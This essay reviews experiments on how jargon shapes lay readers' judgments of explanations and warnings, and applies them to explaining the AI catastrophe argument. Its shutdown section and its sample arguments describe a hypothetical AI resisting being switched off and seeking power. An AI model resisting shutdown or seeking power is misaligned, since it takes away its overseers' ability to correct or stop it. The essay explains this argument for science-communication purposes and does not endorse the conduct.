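Another 421 people rated these explanations without having seen the originals. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher for quality than those by people who had read plain text. Explanations that dropped it scored only 0.14 points higher, which could be due to chance. Jargon seems to impress people who hear an explanation secondhand too, but only if the person retelling it keeps the jargon, and most people don't. However, the people who kept the jargon chose to do so, and they may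 also have been better at explaining things in other ways.

This analysis was not part of the published plan. Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would make readers overrate their own explanations, but readers in every group underrated them. The finding about lost jargon is therefore more tentative than the main results.

### When trusting the unknown word is reasonable

Cruz and Lombrozo call the higher ratings inflated because the ratings don't reliably track the quality of an explanation, but they don't think readers are necessarily being irrational. Nobody can check more than a small part of science, so a reader may treat "base excision repair" as a placeholder for an explanation that other people have, just as most people are content to know that a car has a transmission without knowing how it works. A technical term can also signal that there is an underlying cause to find.

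Jargon also made readers more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, the reverse of the easiness effect that Scharrer's group found with plain texts. Cruz and Lombrozo (2024), in *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, an early summary of the first three experiments, listed this among the harmful effects of jargon. In the full article they call it "arguably a beneficial effect", since laypeople are usually not well placed to judge scientific explanations alone. The second view seems right as long as readers do ask, but those already satisfied with an explanation may never do so.

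Deferring to experts is reasonable only if some expert understands the term, and readers who accepted "plotens" were relying on experts who don't exist. Cruz and Lombrozo expect their results to depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant, and suspect that a better informed or more sceptical audience would respond differently.

The community that uses a term can also matter. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, report that American partisans found a circular explanation more informative if its label was well established in a political community, even the opposing one. But they found it more persuasive when the label belonged to their own side.

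### An AI that resists being shut down

The AI catastrophe argument includes the claim that a sufficiently advanced AI would resist being shut down. Writers often support this with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The sentence "it will resist shutdown because of instrumental convergence" briefly explains the claim to people who know the term, but it gives newcomers only a label, much like the readers who were told that Randy had Depathapy.

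A writer could explain the claim in at least four ways:

- Circular, plain: "It will resist shutdown because systems like this tend to keep themselves running."
- Circular, with the term: "It will resist shutdown because of instrumental convergence."
- Steps, plain: "It will have a task to finish, and it can't finish if someone switches it off. So whatever the task is, it has a reason to prevent that, unless its designers find a way to make it accept being switched off."
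- Steps, with the term: the same text, followed by "(researchers call this instrumental convergence)".

These predictions are untested, because none of these experiments used an argument about AI. The version with only the term should be somewhat more satisfying than the plain circular one, by perhaps half a point out of seven, but harder to understand. The plain version with steps should do clearly better than both. Adding the term to the steps should make them no more satisfying and a little harder to follow. The added difficulty may be small, because readers would meet only one term, made of fairly ordinary words, after they had learned its meaning.

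The gap between the versions should widen when someone asks a follow-up question, such as why a machine would mind being switched off. People who have read the steps can answer it, but most who have read only the term can't, and many of them would then think less of the explanation. If they explained the argument to a friend, most would probably drop the term and say only that the AI will resist.

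Spelling out the steps also shows readers where they might disagree. For instance, they may think designers will manage to make an AI accept being switched off. A writer might use the term to avoid that argument, but the ratings suggest that readers would not find the term more satisfying than the steps.

The biggest reason to doubt these predictions is that Cruz and Lombrozo's readers had little reason to question what was being explained. Readers who already accept that candy can spark can be satisfied by an answer that merely sounds as if it names a cause. Many readers doubt that an AI would resist shutdown, so for them "instrumental convergence" would have to work as a reason to believe the claim. A term that only seems to fill a gap in an explanation may increase belief much less than it increases satisfaction.

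## Does jargon weaken a warning of danger?

Jargon makes many warnings harder to read, but researchers haven't shown that it makes them less believable. The main experiment on the question is best known for finding that jargon did no harm in messages about COVID-19 but reduced persuasion in messages about less urgent topics. That reduction includes only the effect jargon has by making messages harder to read. When the rest of jargon's effect is included, most of the harm disappears, and the jargon versions do better on several ratings.

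### An experiment in the first weeks of lockdown

Shulman and Bullock (2020) collected the data for *Don't dumb it down* between 24 March and 4 April 2020, when most US states were in the early stages of lockdown. They recruited 393 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A computer assigned each person to read about COVID-19, flooding or the federal government's policy on national emergencies. Half read a version with technical terms and half read one in plain words, so about 65 people read each of the six versions.

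Everyone with the same topic first saw the same short introduction. The next screen described the topic in 105 words, and the last gave 98 words of advice on preparing for an emergency, which was the same for all three topics. Only those last two screens differed between the jargon and plain versions. For example, in the texts that the team printed with a later study, the jargon version uses "zoonotic pathogen" where the plain one uses "germ transmitted from animals to humans".

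Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how easy the text felt, how much they resisted it, how credible it was, and how serious a risk the topic posed to health, safety and prosperity. Shulman and Bullock call a fifth scale "perceived severity", but its statements, such as "my chances of contracting/experiencing [TOPIC] are high", measured how personally threatened readers felt.

Jargon lowered fluency by 0.74 points for the policy text and 0.47 points for the flood text. It raised fluency by 0.11 points for the COVID-19 text, which could easily be due to chance.

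The contrast between COVID-19 and floods is less certain than these figures suggest. The effect of jargon on fluency differed by 0.59 points between the two topics, with a 95% interval from −1.19 to +0.02, so the difference just misses statistical significance. Only the contrast between COVID-19 and the policy text is clearly significant, and the policy text is hardly a warning, since it describes the National Response Framework, a government plan for dealing with disasters. The strongest evidence that urgency makes a warning less vulnerable to jargon therefore comes from comparing a warning with a description of a plan.

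### Did readers care too much to mind the jargon?

Shulman and Bullock explain their result with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In this theory, people who want to get a question right examine the substance of a message, while people who don't care much rely on cues such as its style. In March 2020 nearly everyone had a reason to care about COVID-19. Floods were a less immediate danger, and few people had any reason to care about the policy. Shulman and Bullock conclude that experts may not need to "dumb down" their language in a crisis.

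The researchers did not measure how motivated readers were in the earlier study. In the later study, which used the same three topics, they asked readers how urgent each one seemed. COVID-19 averaged 5.96 out of 7, floods 5.06 and the policy 5.00. The researchers had meant floods to seem more urgent than the policy, but readers' ratings of the two did not differ detectably.

The theory also doesn't fully fit the data. It implies that motivated readers should give less weight to difficulty when they judge a message, but should still notice that "zoonotic pathogen" is a difficult phrase. Shulman and Bullock, however, found that the COVID-19 jargon didn't feel difficult. Their statistical model allowed the effect of jargon on fluency to vary by topic, but they assumed that fluency had the same effect on belief for every topic. The experiment therefore did not test whether readers of the COVID-19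 message were better at ignoring difficulty.

Familiarity could explain the result more simply. By late March the news was full of the virus, and people may have already learned many of the terms in the COVID-19 message, as Shulman and Bullock mention. They also used only one text for each topic, so any quirk of the flood text would look like an effect of floods.

Shulman and Bullock first offered participants $0.80, then raised the fee to $2.00 because too few people were signing up. People who received the higher fee, and who took the survey up to a week later, rated the texts 0.67 points harder to read, a difference nearly as large as the effect of jargon on the policy text. The researchers could not explain this difference.

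### Adding the direct effect

Shulman and Bullock's conclusion about persuasion rests on indirect effects. For the policy text, jargon lowered credibility by 0.22 points by making the text harder to read. But their results also include a direct effect of jargon on credibility, which was +0.35. The sum is positive:

−0.22 + 0.35 = +0.13

The same addition for the other topics and ratings gives:

| Rating (1–7) | Topic | Indirect effect of jargon | Direct effect | Sum |
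|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | COVID-19 | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.40 |
| | Floods | −0.16 | +0.35 | +0.19 |
| | Policy | −0.22 | +0.35 | +0.13 |
| Resistance | COVID-19 | −0.06 | −0.29 | −0.35 |
| | Floods | +0.26 | −0.29 | −0.03 |
| | Policy | +0.41 | −0.29 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | COVID-19 | +0.02 | +0.33 | +0.35 |
| | Floods | −0.08 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| | Policy | −0.14 | +0.33 | +0.19 |

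A persuasive warning should score high on credibility and perceived risk and low on resistance. By that standard, jargon did worse only on resistance to the policy text. It made no real difference to resistance for floods, and the versions with jargon scored better on the other measures.

These sums are not significance tests. About 64 people read each version of the policy text, so a difference in credibility would have a standard error of about 0.18 points, and +0.13 is indistinguishable from zero. For the same text, the sums for resistance and risk are also smaller than their standard errors.

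The totals for single topics are also less reliable because the model estimated one direct effect of jargon, meaning its effect apart from making the text harder to read, for the COVID-19, flood and policy texts together. If the direct benefit came mostly from the COVID-19 text, the true total for the policy text would be lower than +0.13 and might be negative.

Averaging across the three topics avoids that problem, because the result should be close to the plain difference between everyone who read jargon and everyone who didn't. On average, jargon raised credibility by about 0.24 points and perceived risk by about 0.26, and it lowered resistance by about 0.09. The spread of the ratings suggests standard errors of about 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The gains in credibility and perceived risk are a little over twice their standard errors, so they would probably just pass a conventional significance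 test, but the difference in resistance would not. This rough calculation from published figures gives no sign that jargon made these messages less persuasive overall.

*Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject* (2023) uses the term competitive mediation for cases where direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. The split between the two effects is much less reliable than their sum, so it is weak evidence that jargon has a hidden benefit of 0.35 points of credibility. Such a benefit might arise because jargon makes the author seem like an expert, but Shulman and Bullock didn't ask about expertise.

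If some participants rate everything favourably, the link between ease and credibility will look stronger than it is. The estimated loss of credibility due to difficulty will then be too large, and the estimated direct effect will be too positive by the same amount, so the total effect stays the same.

Researchers disagree about whether to estimate the direct effect. The preprint *Concerning the c′ Path* criticises routinely estimating it in PROCESS, the software that Shulman and Bullock used, and argues that doing so can undermine the causal conclusions that experiments are designed to support. But leaving it out here would mean assuming that jargon affects belief only by making a text harder to read, and that assumption can't explain how credibility, resistance and perceived risk changed.

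### Later in the pandemic

Elizabeth Riggs then joined Shulman and Bullock for a larger study, which Shulman (2026) lists in *Curriculum Vitae* as *The interplay between jargon, motivation, and fatigue* (2021). They published their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment three times, in late May, mid-October and mid-December 2020, with 1,830 different people in all.

Over the three rounds, jargon made all three topics harder to read, lowering fluency by 0.57 points for the policy text, 0.44 for floods and 0.25 for COVID-19. In May the effect of jargon clearly depended on the topic, as it had in the spring. In October and December the effect no longer differed detectably between topics.

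The team had considered two reasons why jargon might start to harm the COVID-19 message. If people were tiring of the subject, jargon should do the most harm in December, no matter how dangerous the virus was by then. If people's attention depended on the level of threat, jargon should do the most harm whenever the virus was receding. New US cases averaged about 21,000 a day around the May survey, 59,000 in October and 227,000 in December.

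The December results for the COVID-19 messages depended on whether the team adjusted for inattentive respondents. To identify them, the survey asked how often people had suffered a fatal heart attack while watching television in the past year. About 24% gave an answer other than "never", and another 7% gave none. With the adjustment, jargon had detectable indirect effects on two of the four ratings in October and none in December. Without it, jargon had such effects on two ratings in October and all four in December. The team took the adjusted results as support for the urgency explanation and the unadjusted results as support for fatigue, and did not choose between them.

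Urgency seems the weaker explanation, at least if it is measured by case numbers. The virus was spreading most slowly in May, when neither analysis found an effect of jargon. It was spreading nearly three times as fast in October, which the team describes as a relative lull. People may still have felt more threatened in May, when the disease was new, but in that case novelty explains the pattern better than danger does.

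The change over time is also evidence against the idea that familiar words protected the COVID-19 message in the spring. The jargon included "social distancing", which readers must have known by December. If familiarity were the whole explanation, jargon should have become less of a problem as the year went on.

These results don't show that individuals grew tired, because each round surveyed a new group, and the groups differed in race and political affiliation. Only about 100 people read each version in each round. Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, followed the same people through two surveys about COVID-19 and flu vaccine messages, which is a better design for studying fatigue. People who had seen more of the messages were more tired of them, but the study was about repetition, so it doesn't show whether tired readers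 mind jargon more.

The effects on persuasion were small even in the larger study. By making the texts harder to read, jargon raised resistance by 0.23 points and lowered credibility by 0.08, equivalent to about one reader in twelve lowering their rating by one step. These are again indirect effects, so the plain versions may not have been more credible overall.

### A dangerous technology or a believable warning

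Jargon can raise or lower perceived risk, and which one helps the writer depends on the text's purpose. Bullock and colleagues found that jargon indirectly made new technologies seem slightly more dangerous. In the experiments on emergencies, which used a scale from the same research, jargon indirectly lowered perceived risk by 0.08 points for floods and 0.14 for the policy topic, and by 0.06 points overall in the larger follow-up. The researchers had expected an increase in the follow-up and described the drop as surprising.

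These opposite results are less surprising given what the texts argued, because in both cases the difficult text moved readers away from its message. The paragraphs about technology mostly presented a promising invention, so readers who resisted them had reason to think the invention more dangerous. The flood warning told readers that floods are dangerous, so those who doubted it had reason to worry less.

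Difficult language may also affect how people feel about a subject, whatever the text argues. In an experiment in *If it's difficult to pronounce, it must be risky*, 35 students judged amusement-park rides by their names alone. Those who wanted to avoid feeling sick thought that rides with names such as "Vaiveahtoishi" were riskier than rides with names such as "Chunta" (4.35 against 3.02 out of 7). Those looking for excitement thought the rides with hard names were more adventurous (4.04 against 3.06). Song and Schwarz infer that hard names feel unfamiliar, and that people associate unfamiliar things with both danger and thrills. The samples were very small and the related finding about food additives did not replicate with new names, so the effect is not established and needs more testing.

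If both processes are real, an article about AI that is full of unfamiliar terms could make the technology feel more threatening but its author less believable. That might be good enough for an author who only wants people to be wary of AI, but an author arguing that AI could kill everyone needs readers to accept a chain of reasoning as well as feel uneasy.

The pandemic experiments show some sign of this split. Readers who found a text harder rated the hazard as less of a risk to society but rated their own chances of being harmed as higher. Jargon therefore had a positive indirect effect on this sense of personal threat, of +0.17 for floods and +0.29 for the policy topic. The team interpreted this outcome in opposite ways. In 2020 Shulman and Bullock counted a greater sense of personal threat as a sign of an effective warning, so by their own standard the difficulty had helped. In the follow-up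 they listed it among the negative reactions that jargon should provoke.

Careless answering is another possible cause. Someone who clicks "agree" on everything will seem to resist the message and expect a flood, but their credibility rating will look ordinary because most people agreed that the messages were credible. The follow-up results fit this explanation. A model based on wording, fluency and the heart-attack question explained 51% of the variation in resistance and 37% in personal threat, but only 6% in credibility and 3% in risk to society. Some of the apparent link between finding a message hard to read and fear may therefore come from people who barely read it.

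Difficulty doesn't always reduce credibility, at least with pictures. Skulmowski and Rey (2020), in *Visualizing pathogens*, showed 50 people, nearly all of them students, computer-generated bacteria with either smooth, rounded shapes or spiky ones that are harder for the eye to process. The spiky bacteria seemed more likely to cause serious illness, and their pictures seemed more credible, but the written information beside the pictures did not. Spikes may also look dangerous for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to process, so the result is weak evidence about difficult words.

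No experiment described here measured both how threatening a technology seemed and how much readers trusted the person warning about it. In the pandemic studies, researchers asked readers whether the message was accurate and attributed its claims to bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many AI warnings come from people readers have never heard of. A public agency's name may have kept credibility high despite the jargon. If so, jargon would damage an unknown writer's credibility more.

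### Is AI catastrophe an urgent threat or a remote one?

AI catastrophe probably resembles floods more than COVID-19 in March 2020 for most people who come across the argument by chance. The virus was already changing their daily lives, and the message told them what to do about it. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, and a typical reader has no comparable steps to take. If Shulman and Bullock are right about motivation, such readers will notice difficult wording and be affected by it. Readers who have sought out a book on the subject, or whose job is at stake, are closer to the pandemic case.

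How urgent the danger really is makes no difference here, because readers bring their own sense of urgency to the text. Someone who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years may write as if readers already felt the danger was urgent. Polls can show how worried the public is about AI, but a worried person may still find a particular article dull.

The comparison between floods and AI is also less reliable because almost everyone accepts that floods happen, while many readers doubt that AI could kill everyone. The average credibility rating across the three topics was 5.87 out of 7. Doubtful readers' ratings have more room to change in either direction, falling if the jargon annoys them or rising if it persuades them that the writer knows the subject. The pandemic experiments can't show which would happen, because hardly any of their readers needed convincing.

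Jargon may put off suspicious readers the most. In *Left Out*, Schnepf, Lux and colleagues (2021) gave 617 people scientific statements about wearing masks, written in either complex or simple language with nearly identical content. They expected the complex version to reduce trust in the message, trust in science and willingness to follow the advice. It did so only among people with a strong conspiracy mentality, a tendency to blame events on powerful groups acting in secret. Schnepf and colleagues think these readers are quicker to see difficult language as a sign that they don't belong. They had planned this analysis as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

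The result is still useful for people writing about AI, because some readers already suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. If these readers respond as the mask study suggests, jargon would do the most harm among the people who are hardest to convince. An average over all readers could hide this harm, and might also hide a benefit among people who take jargon as a sign of expertise.

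The follow-up study also raises a problem for warnings repeated for years. If the explanation is fatigue, readers tolerate jargon only while a danger is new, and AI warnings may already be past that stage for people who follow the news. If attention instead rises and falls with the threat, readers would tolerate more jargon after a serious AI accident. Plain wording is safer under either explanation, since a writer rarely knows how much attention readers will give. In the pandemic experiments, it made the texts easier to read in nearly every case. It may also have lowered credibility by about a quarter of a point, but that estimate comes from one study that wasn't designed to measure the effect.

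## Would rationalist vocabulary affect lay readers as scientific jargon does?

Rationalist vocabulary would probably make an argument harder to read, as scientific jargon does, but it is less likely to make the writer seem expert. Technical-sounding terms such as "instrumental convergence" are the most similar to scientific jargon. Slang such as "foom" is less similar because it doesn't sound scientific, as are ordinary words such as "alignment", which readers can misunderstand without finding the text difficult. The experiments on scientific jargon used none of these words, so this answer relies on surveys, research into similar vocabulary and analogy.

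### Five ways a term can fail

A newcomer could not work out what some of the terms mean from their names. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an extremely capable AI could pursue almost any goal. Instrumental convergence, as in the shutdown example, would give such an AI a reason to seek power whatever its goal. These terms are the most like scientific jargon, so they will probably make a sentence harder to read, and readers may mistake them for a reason that the argument hasn't given.

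"Alignment" and "update" are everyday words with special senses. Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people want, but the word can also describe the position of car wheels or agreement between politicians. To update is to change how likely you think something is because of new evidence, but "I updated a lot after the last model came out" could easily sound like it is about installing software. Readers know both words, so they might rate the text as easy and still misunderstand it.

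Writers can miss such words too. Lombrozo's NHPR commentary on hidden jargon gives the example of "know". Most philosophers hold that people can only know things that are true, while non-philosophers will say that people once knew that stress caused ulcers. "Goal" is probably the equivalent in arguments about AI. Rationalists tend to say that a system has a goal if it reliably acts to bring something about, whether or not it is conscious. A lay reader is more likely to think of a wish. The word appears in nearly every plain version of the argument.

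The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which destroys humanity in the process. Rationalists use it to show that an AI could be deadly without malice. Newcomers know what a paperclip is, so defining the words won't help them much. But they may mistake the illustration for a prediction, and dismiss the argument because nobody would put a paperclip machine in charge of the world.

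"Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps in days or weeks. The word imitates the sound of something taking off. Readers have to learn what it means, as they would with a scientific term, but it gives them no reason to think that a scientist wrote the text. "Intelligence explosion", an older name for much the same idea, gives readers more of a clue to its meaning.

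"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, written in the notation of probability theory. A figure such as 20% is easy to understand, but "doom" could mean extinction, a permanent loss of control or something milder, and people often give the figure without a date. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes estimates from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. A lay reader who sees that range may reasonably conclude that the number is an opinion expressed as a percentage.

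### How many people know the words?

Field surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, and asked them how well they knew four terms from AI safety research.

| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
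| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

In Field's survey, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% recognised the name. The abstract is therefore wrong to say that only 21% "had heard of" it. Still, these figures probably overstate how well AI researchers in general know the terms. About one respondent in eleven was an AI safety researcher, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and people interested in the subject were presumably more likely to reply.

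This is not especially damning, because specialists often don't know each other's terms. Of the same experts, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, or knew only the name.

A more useful finding for writers is that 51% of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many of them must have accepted something close to the conclusion of instrumental convergence without knowing the term well, though perhaps for other reasons, such as science fiction or experience with badly behaved software.

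Experts who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but worrying about AI could just as easily lead people to read about it. Field also found that 29% of those familiar with instrumental convergence thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. The familiar group had only about 23 people, so that gap could be due to chance.

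Someone can know a word without drawing the usual conclusion from it. One of Field's experts, asked about misconceptions, wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and argued that current language models have no objectives of their own. The same word appears in the orthogonality thesis, which is used to argue that an intelligent machine could have dangerous objectives.

Lay readers know much less of this vocabulary. "LLM", short for large language model, is the usual name for the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it appears often in news about AI. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what the letters stand for, 34% answered correctly, 48% weren't sure, and the rest got it wrong. Among Generation Z, 60% knew, compared with 18% of baby boomers. Even among people who use AI every day, only 41% knew. The survey was online, so some people may have looked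 up the answer despite being asked not to.

Neither survey tested the public on rationalist terms. But if only a third of Americans can expand the industry's most common abbreviation, and only a fifth of AI experts know instrumental convergence well, probably no more than a few per cent of lay readers could explain it, so a writer should assume that almost nobody in a general audience knows it.

### Familiar words that mislead

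Surveys of which words people recognise are little help with words like "alignment", which everybody recognises. The closest evidence comes from climate change, where scientists also use ordinary words in special senses. In 2021, Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about eight terms from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

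"Mitigation", which means action to slow climate change, was the hardest term. In *Climate change challenge*, the university's account of the study, Ignon reports that more than half of the participants connected it with law or insurance, where it means limiting a loss. According to the climate news site Grist, another third seemed to confuse it with "mediation". Participants generally said they understood "sustainable", but 13 of the 20 took "development" in "sustainable development" to mean housing and infrastructure.

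"Abrupt change" is the more worrying case for anyone who writes about alignment, because participants rated it the easiest of the eight terms, yet some thought it meant a change in a person's own behaviour. They were surprised to learn that an abrupt change in the climate can take centuries. Only three of the 20 participants mentioned the climate when they first explained "tipping point". Reading the terms in a sentence often didn't help, because the IPCC's sentences were long and contained other difficult terms. A paragraph that puts "alignment" next to "foom" would have the same problem.

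Twenty interviews can show what kinds of mistakes people make but not how common they are, and the rates can differ a lot between studies. In a later experiment, *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding*, Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues (2025) found that only 3% of their 285 participants confused mitigation with mediation or negotiation. Most participants were university students, and three-quarters lived in Germany, although the survey was in English.

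Half the participants read the IPCC's sentences, and the rest read versions that followed the interviewers' advice on plainer wording. All then explained the eight terms, and two coders scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for correctness. Readers of the plainer versions averaged 0.66, against 0.54 for the original wording. They also found the terms easier and were more confident in their answers. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the plainer sentences partly contained the answers. The two groups did not differ detectably in how far they intended to behave sustainably (5.33 against 5.18 out of 7).

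The gain varied a lot by term. "Carbon dioxide removal" improved the most, probably because the new version specified that the carbon dioxide comes out of the air. "Adaptation" became "adaptation, like adjusting to climate change", which is a near-synonym with no example. Readers thought that version was easier, but they were not detectably better at explaining the term. An article that explained alignment as "making AI compatible with human values" would probably have the same result. "Getting an AI to do what people want, including when nobody is checking" specifies that the AI's behavior has to match people's wishes.

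Plain wording can also change the claim. Grist describes a tipping point as a point of no return for a part of the climate system, such as an ice shelf or a rainforest. The plainer version, that tipping points are "where it is too late to stop climate change", is a much more sweeping claim. Writers who translate rationalist terms can make the same error, for instance by turning "an AI could have almost any goal" into "an AI will have evil goals".

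### One argument in two vocabularies

Here is a short AI catastrophe argument in rationalist vocabulary, followed by a plain version of about the same length (52 and 58 words):

- Rationalist: "By the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be extremely capable and still have an arbitrary terminal goal, and instrumental convergence implies that it would seek power. If it fooms before researchers solve alignment, the result could be a paperclip maximiser. Many AI researchers have a p(doom) above 10%, so you should update."
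- Plain: "An AI much cleverer than people could end up with almost any goal, and most goals are easier to reach with more power. If it rapidly improves itself before anyone can give it safe goals, it could kill everyone while pursuing its own. Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, so you should worry more."

(A terminal goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The figure in the last sentence comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which, according to Field, roughly 40% of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%.)

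The biggest difference is that the rationalist version only implies that people might die, through the terms "paperclip maximiser" and "doom". A reader who doesn't know those terms could think the worst result is a huge surplus of paperclips. "Update" also leaves out which way to update, which an insider would know but the plain version has to state.

The plain version also gives a reason why the AI would seek power, while the rationalist one only names it. Stating the reason lets a sceptic object that many goals need very little power, or that designers could limit how much an AI can gain.

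In the plain version, "safe goals" leaves unclear what the goals are safe for, and "goal" without "terminal" blurs the distinction between what an AI is after and what it does to get there. A curious reader can search for "instrumental convergence" and find years of argument about it, but searching for "most goals are easier to reach with more power" is less likely to turn up that debate. Adding the term once, in brackets after the explanation, would fix that with two extra words. The plain version is also more alarming, because every reader can understand it.

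Neither version explains why the AI would have goals, why its developers wouldn't notice the problem in time, or how it would kill anybody, and better vocabulary can't fill those gaps.

The rationalist version contains nine terms in three sentences, about as many as the Ohio State paragraphs, which had ten. Lay readers would therefore probably rate it harder to read than the plain version by a similar margin, around 0.7 points out of seven. If researchers tested understanding, the gap should be widest when they ask readers what the writer thinks could happen. It is harder to predict which version readers would believe, because the plain one states a startling claim clearly.

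### Authority and belonging

Most of the experiments used technical terms from science or medicine. Readers who don't know the word "hydrolysis" still know that there are trained chemists, but the orthogonality thesis has no comparable profession behind it. A reader new to the term can't tell that from the words, though, which sound as academic as anything in an economics textbook. Since even Cruz and Lombrozo's invented words impressed readers, opaque rationalist terms could also benefit from the authority of science, at least until the reader learns that they spread through an online forum. "Foom" couldn't, because it doesn't sound academic.

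Reactions to jargon may depend as much on who uses it as on the words themselves. Brown's *Compensatory Conspicuous Communication* describes nine studies of why people use jargon. In a sample of 64,000 dissertations and theses, titles from lower-ranked universities contained more jargon than those from higher-ranked ones. In experiments, people in a low-status position used more jargon because they cared more about how the audience would judge them than about being clear. Columbia Business School, where Brown was a doctoral student, quotes Brown as saying that the team's other research shows that audiences are more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person uses them. This finding is the most relevant here, but the school gives no figures for it.

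If Brown is right, "instrumental convergence" would sound like science when Geoffrey Hinton says it, since he has a Nobel Prize and has warned about AI for several years, but like a clique's private language when an anonymous poster does. Fame wouldn't necessarily undo the harm done by jargon, though, since readers in Thon and Jucks's experiment responded to plain wording as well as to credentials.

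Some of the terms are also closer than others to being ordinary technical language. Nearly half of Field's experts knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and AI companies employ alignment researchers, so "alignment" is already fairly comparable to scientific jargon. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is still mostly an insider term.

A community's private vocabulary also shows who belongs. Earlier research summarised in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (2024) suggests that such language can hide a group's discussions from outsiders and shows that the speaker knows and accepts the group's norms. Because the language changes quickly, using recent terms is an especially strong sign of membership. According to the research reviewed in *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024), people adopt an online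 community's language as they become more involved and drift away from it before they leave. Communities with more specialised and changeable language also keep more of their users.

These are correlations, and a community with a specialised interest may keep its members for other reasons. Still, they suggest that writers keep using shorthand that loses them outside readers because it is useful and companionable among the people they talk to every day. *KISS AI Safety*, a post that urges people to drop such terms in public, makes the same point more bluntly. It tells its intended readers that they needn't "demonstrate [their] fluency in the vocabulary", and says that the rationalists' wider social circle is not immune to competing for status in this way.

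Lay readers may react differently to a forum's vocabulary than to a scientist's. The Ohio State researchers reported that scientific jargon makes readers feel cut off from science. Most people have some reason to care about that, since they went to school and see doctors, but hardly anyone minds not belonging to LessWrong. Readers who feel shut out by rationalist terms are therefore probably less likely to think they are bad at the subject, and more likely to think badly of the group. If so, the terms would mainly lower ratings of the writer's integrity and benevolence, which scientific jargon already lowers somewhat. A few readers presumably like finding a secret vocabulary and want to learn it, which can help recruit members but wouldn't persuade many of the rest.

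### What the people who use these words say

Writers who make the AI catastrophe argument disagree about how much wording matters. Much of the debate has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and shares many members with the rationalists. The writers offer opinion and anecdote. *KISS AI Safety*, for example, gives a four-sentence pitch without jargon and reports that it works "even on non-technical people", but doesn't say how many people heard it or what it was compared with.

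A common objection to plain-language advice is that the claim is strange, not the words. *EA can sound less weird if we want it to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests opening with an AI that does what you asked by some harmful method you didn't intend, rather than with paperclip maximisers. One commenter agreed that outreach should avoid jargon but doubted that this would make the ideas seem much less strange. People find it strange to hear that an AI might kill all the humans, even though that claim contains no jargon.

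Another commenter replied that the sentence sounds strange partly because listeners don't know the reasoning behind it, which, like a mathematical proof, has to be presented in an order they can follow. This is sensible, but it is more about explanation than vocabulary. The climate change experiment by Scharrer's group gives the first commenter some support, because plain wording increased agreement only with claims that students already believed. Replacing "foom" probably won't make a doubtful reader agree, but it should make it more likely that the reader is doubting the actual claim.

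The first commenter also thought that jargon can make the argument sound less strange. If you say that a "goal-directed AI system" may pursue an unwanted goal with catastrophic results, listeners can assume you mean an AI that copies human prejudices, and agree. They can't do that if you say that an AI may deliberately kill everyone. This is plausible because people in the climate interviews often replaced unfamiliar meanings with familiar ones. A survey could therefore find more agreement with the jargon version because people had agreed to a different claim.

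The second commenter was willing to accept some vagueness. They preferred to tell a newcomer that AI might be hard to control, and that some experts therefore think it could be really dangerous, rather than say "an AI might kill us all". In their view, the blunter sentence makes people think of the *Terminator* films and doubt the speaker's judgement, and those impressions last. The first commenter answered that "really dangerous" would also describe a chess-playing robot that breaks a child's finger. Someone who accepts only that AI could be really dangerous may support measures that do little to prevent extinction.

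Which of them is right depends on what the writer wants. A writer who hopes for a second conversation can be vague in the first, but one who wants support for a particular law can't, because people need to know what danger the law is for. The two commenters ended up fairly close. The second replaced "be less weird" with "be legible", meaning clear about one's reasons, and the first was happy with that. *KISS AI Safety* disagrees with the worry about films. It recommends keeping the *Terminator* comparison and correcting the details, because the public already understands the idea of losing control of a powerful machine.

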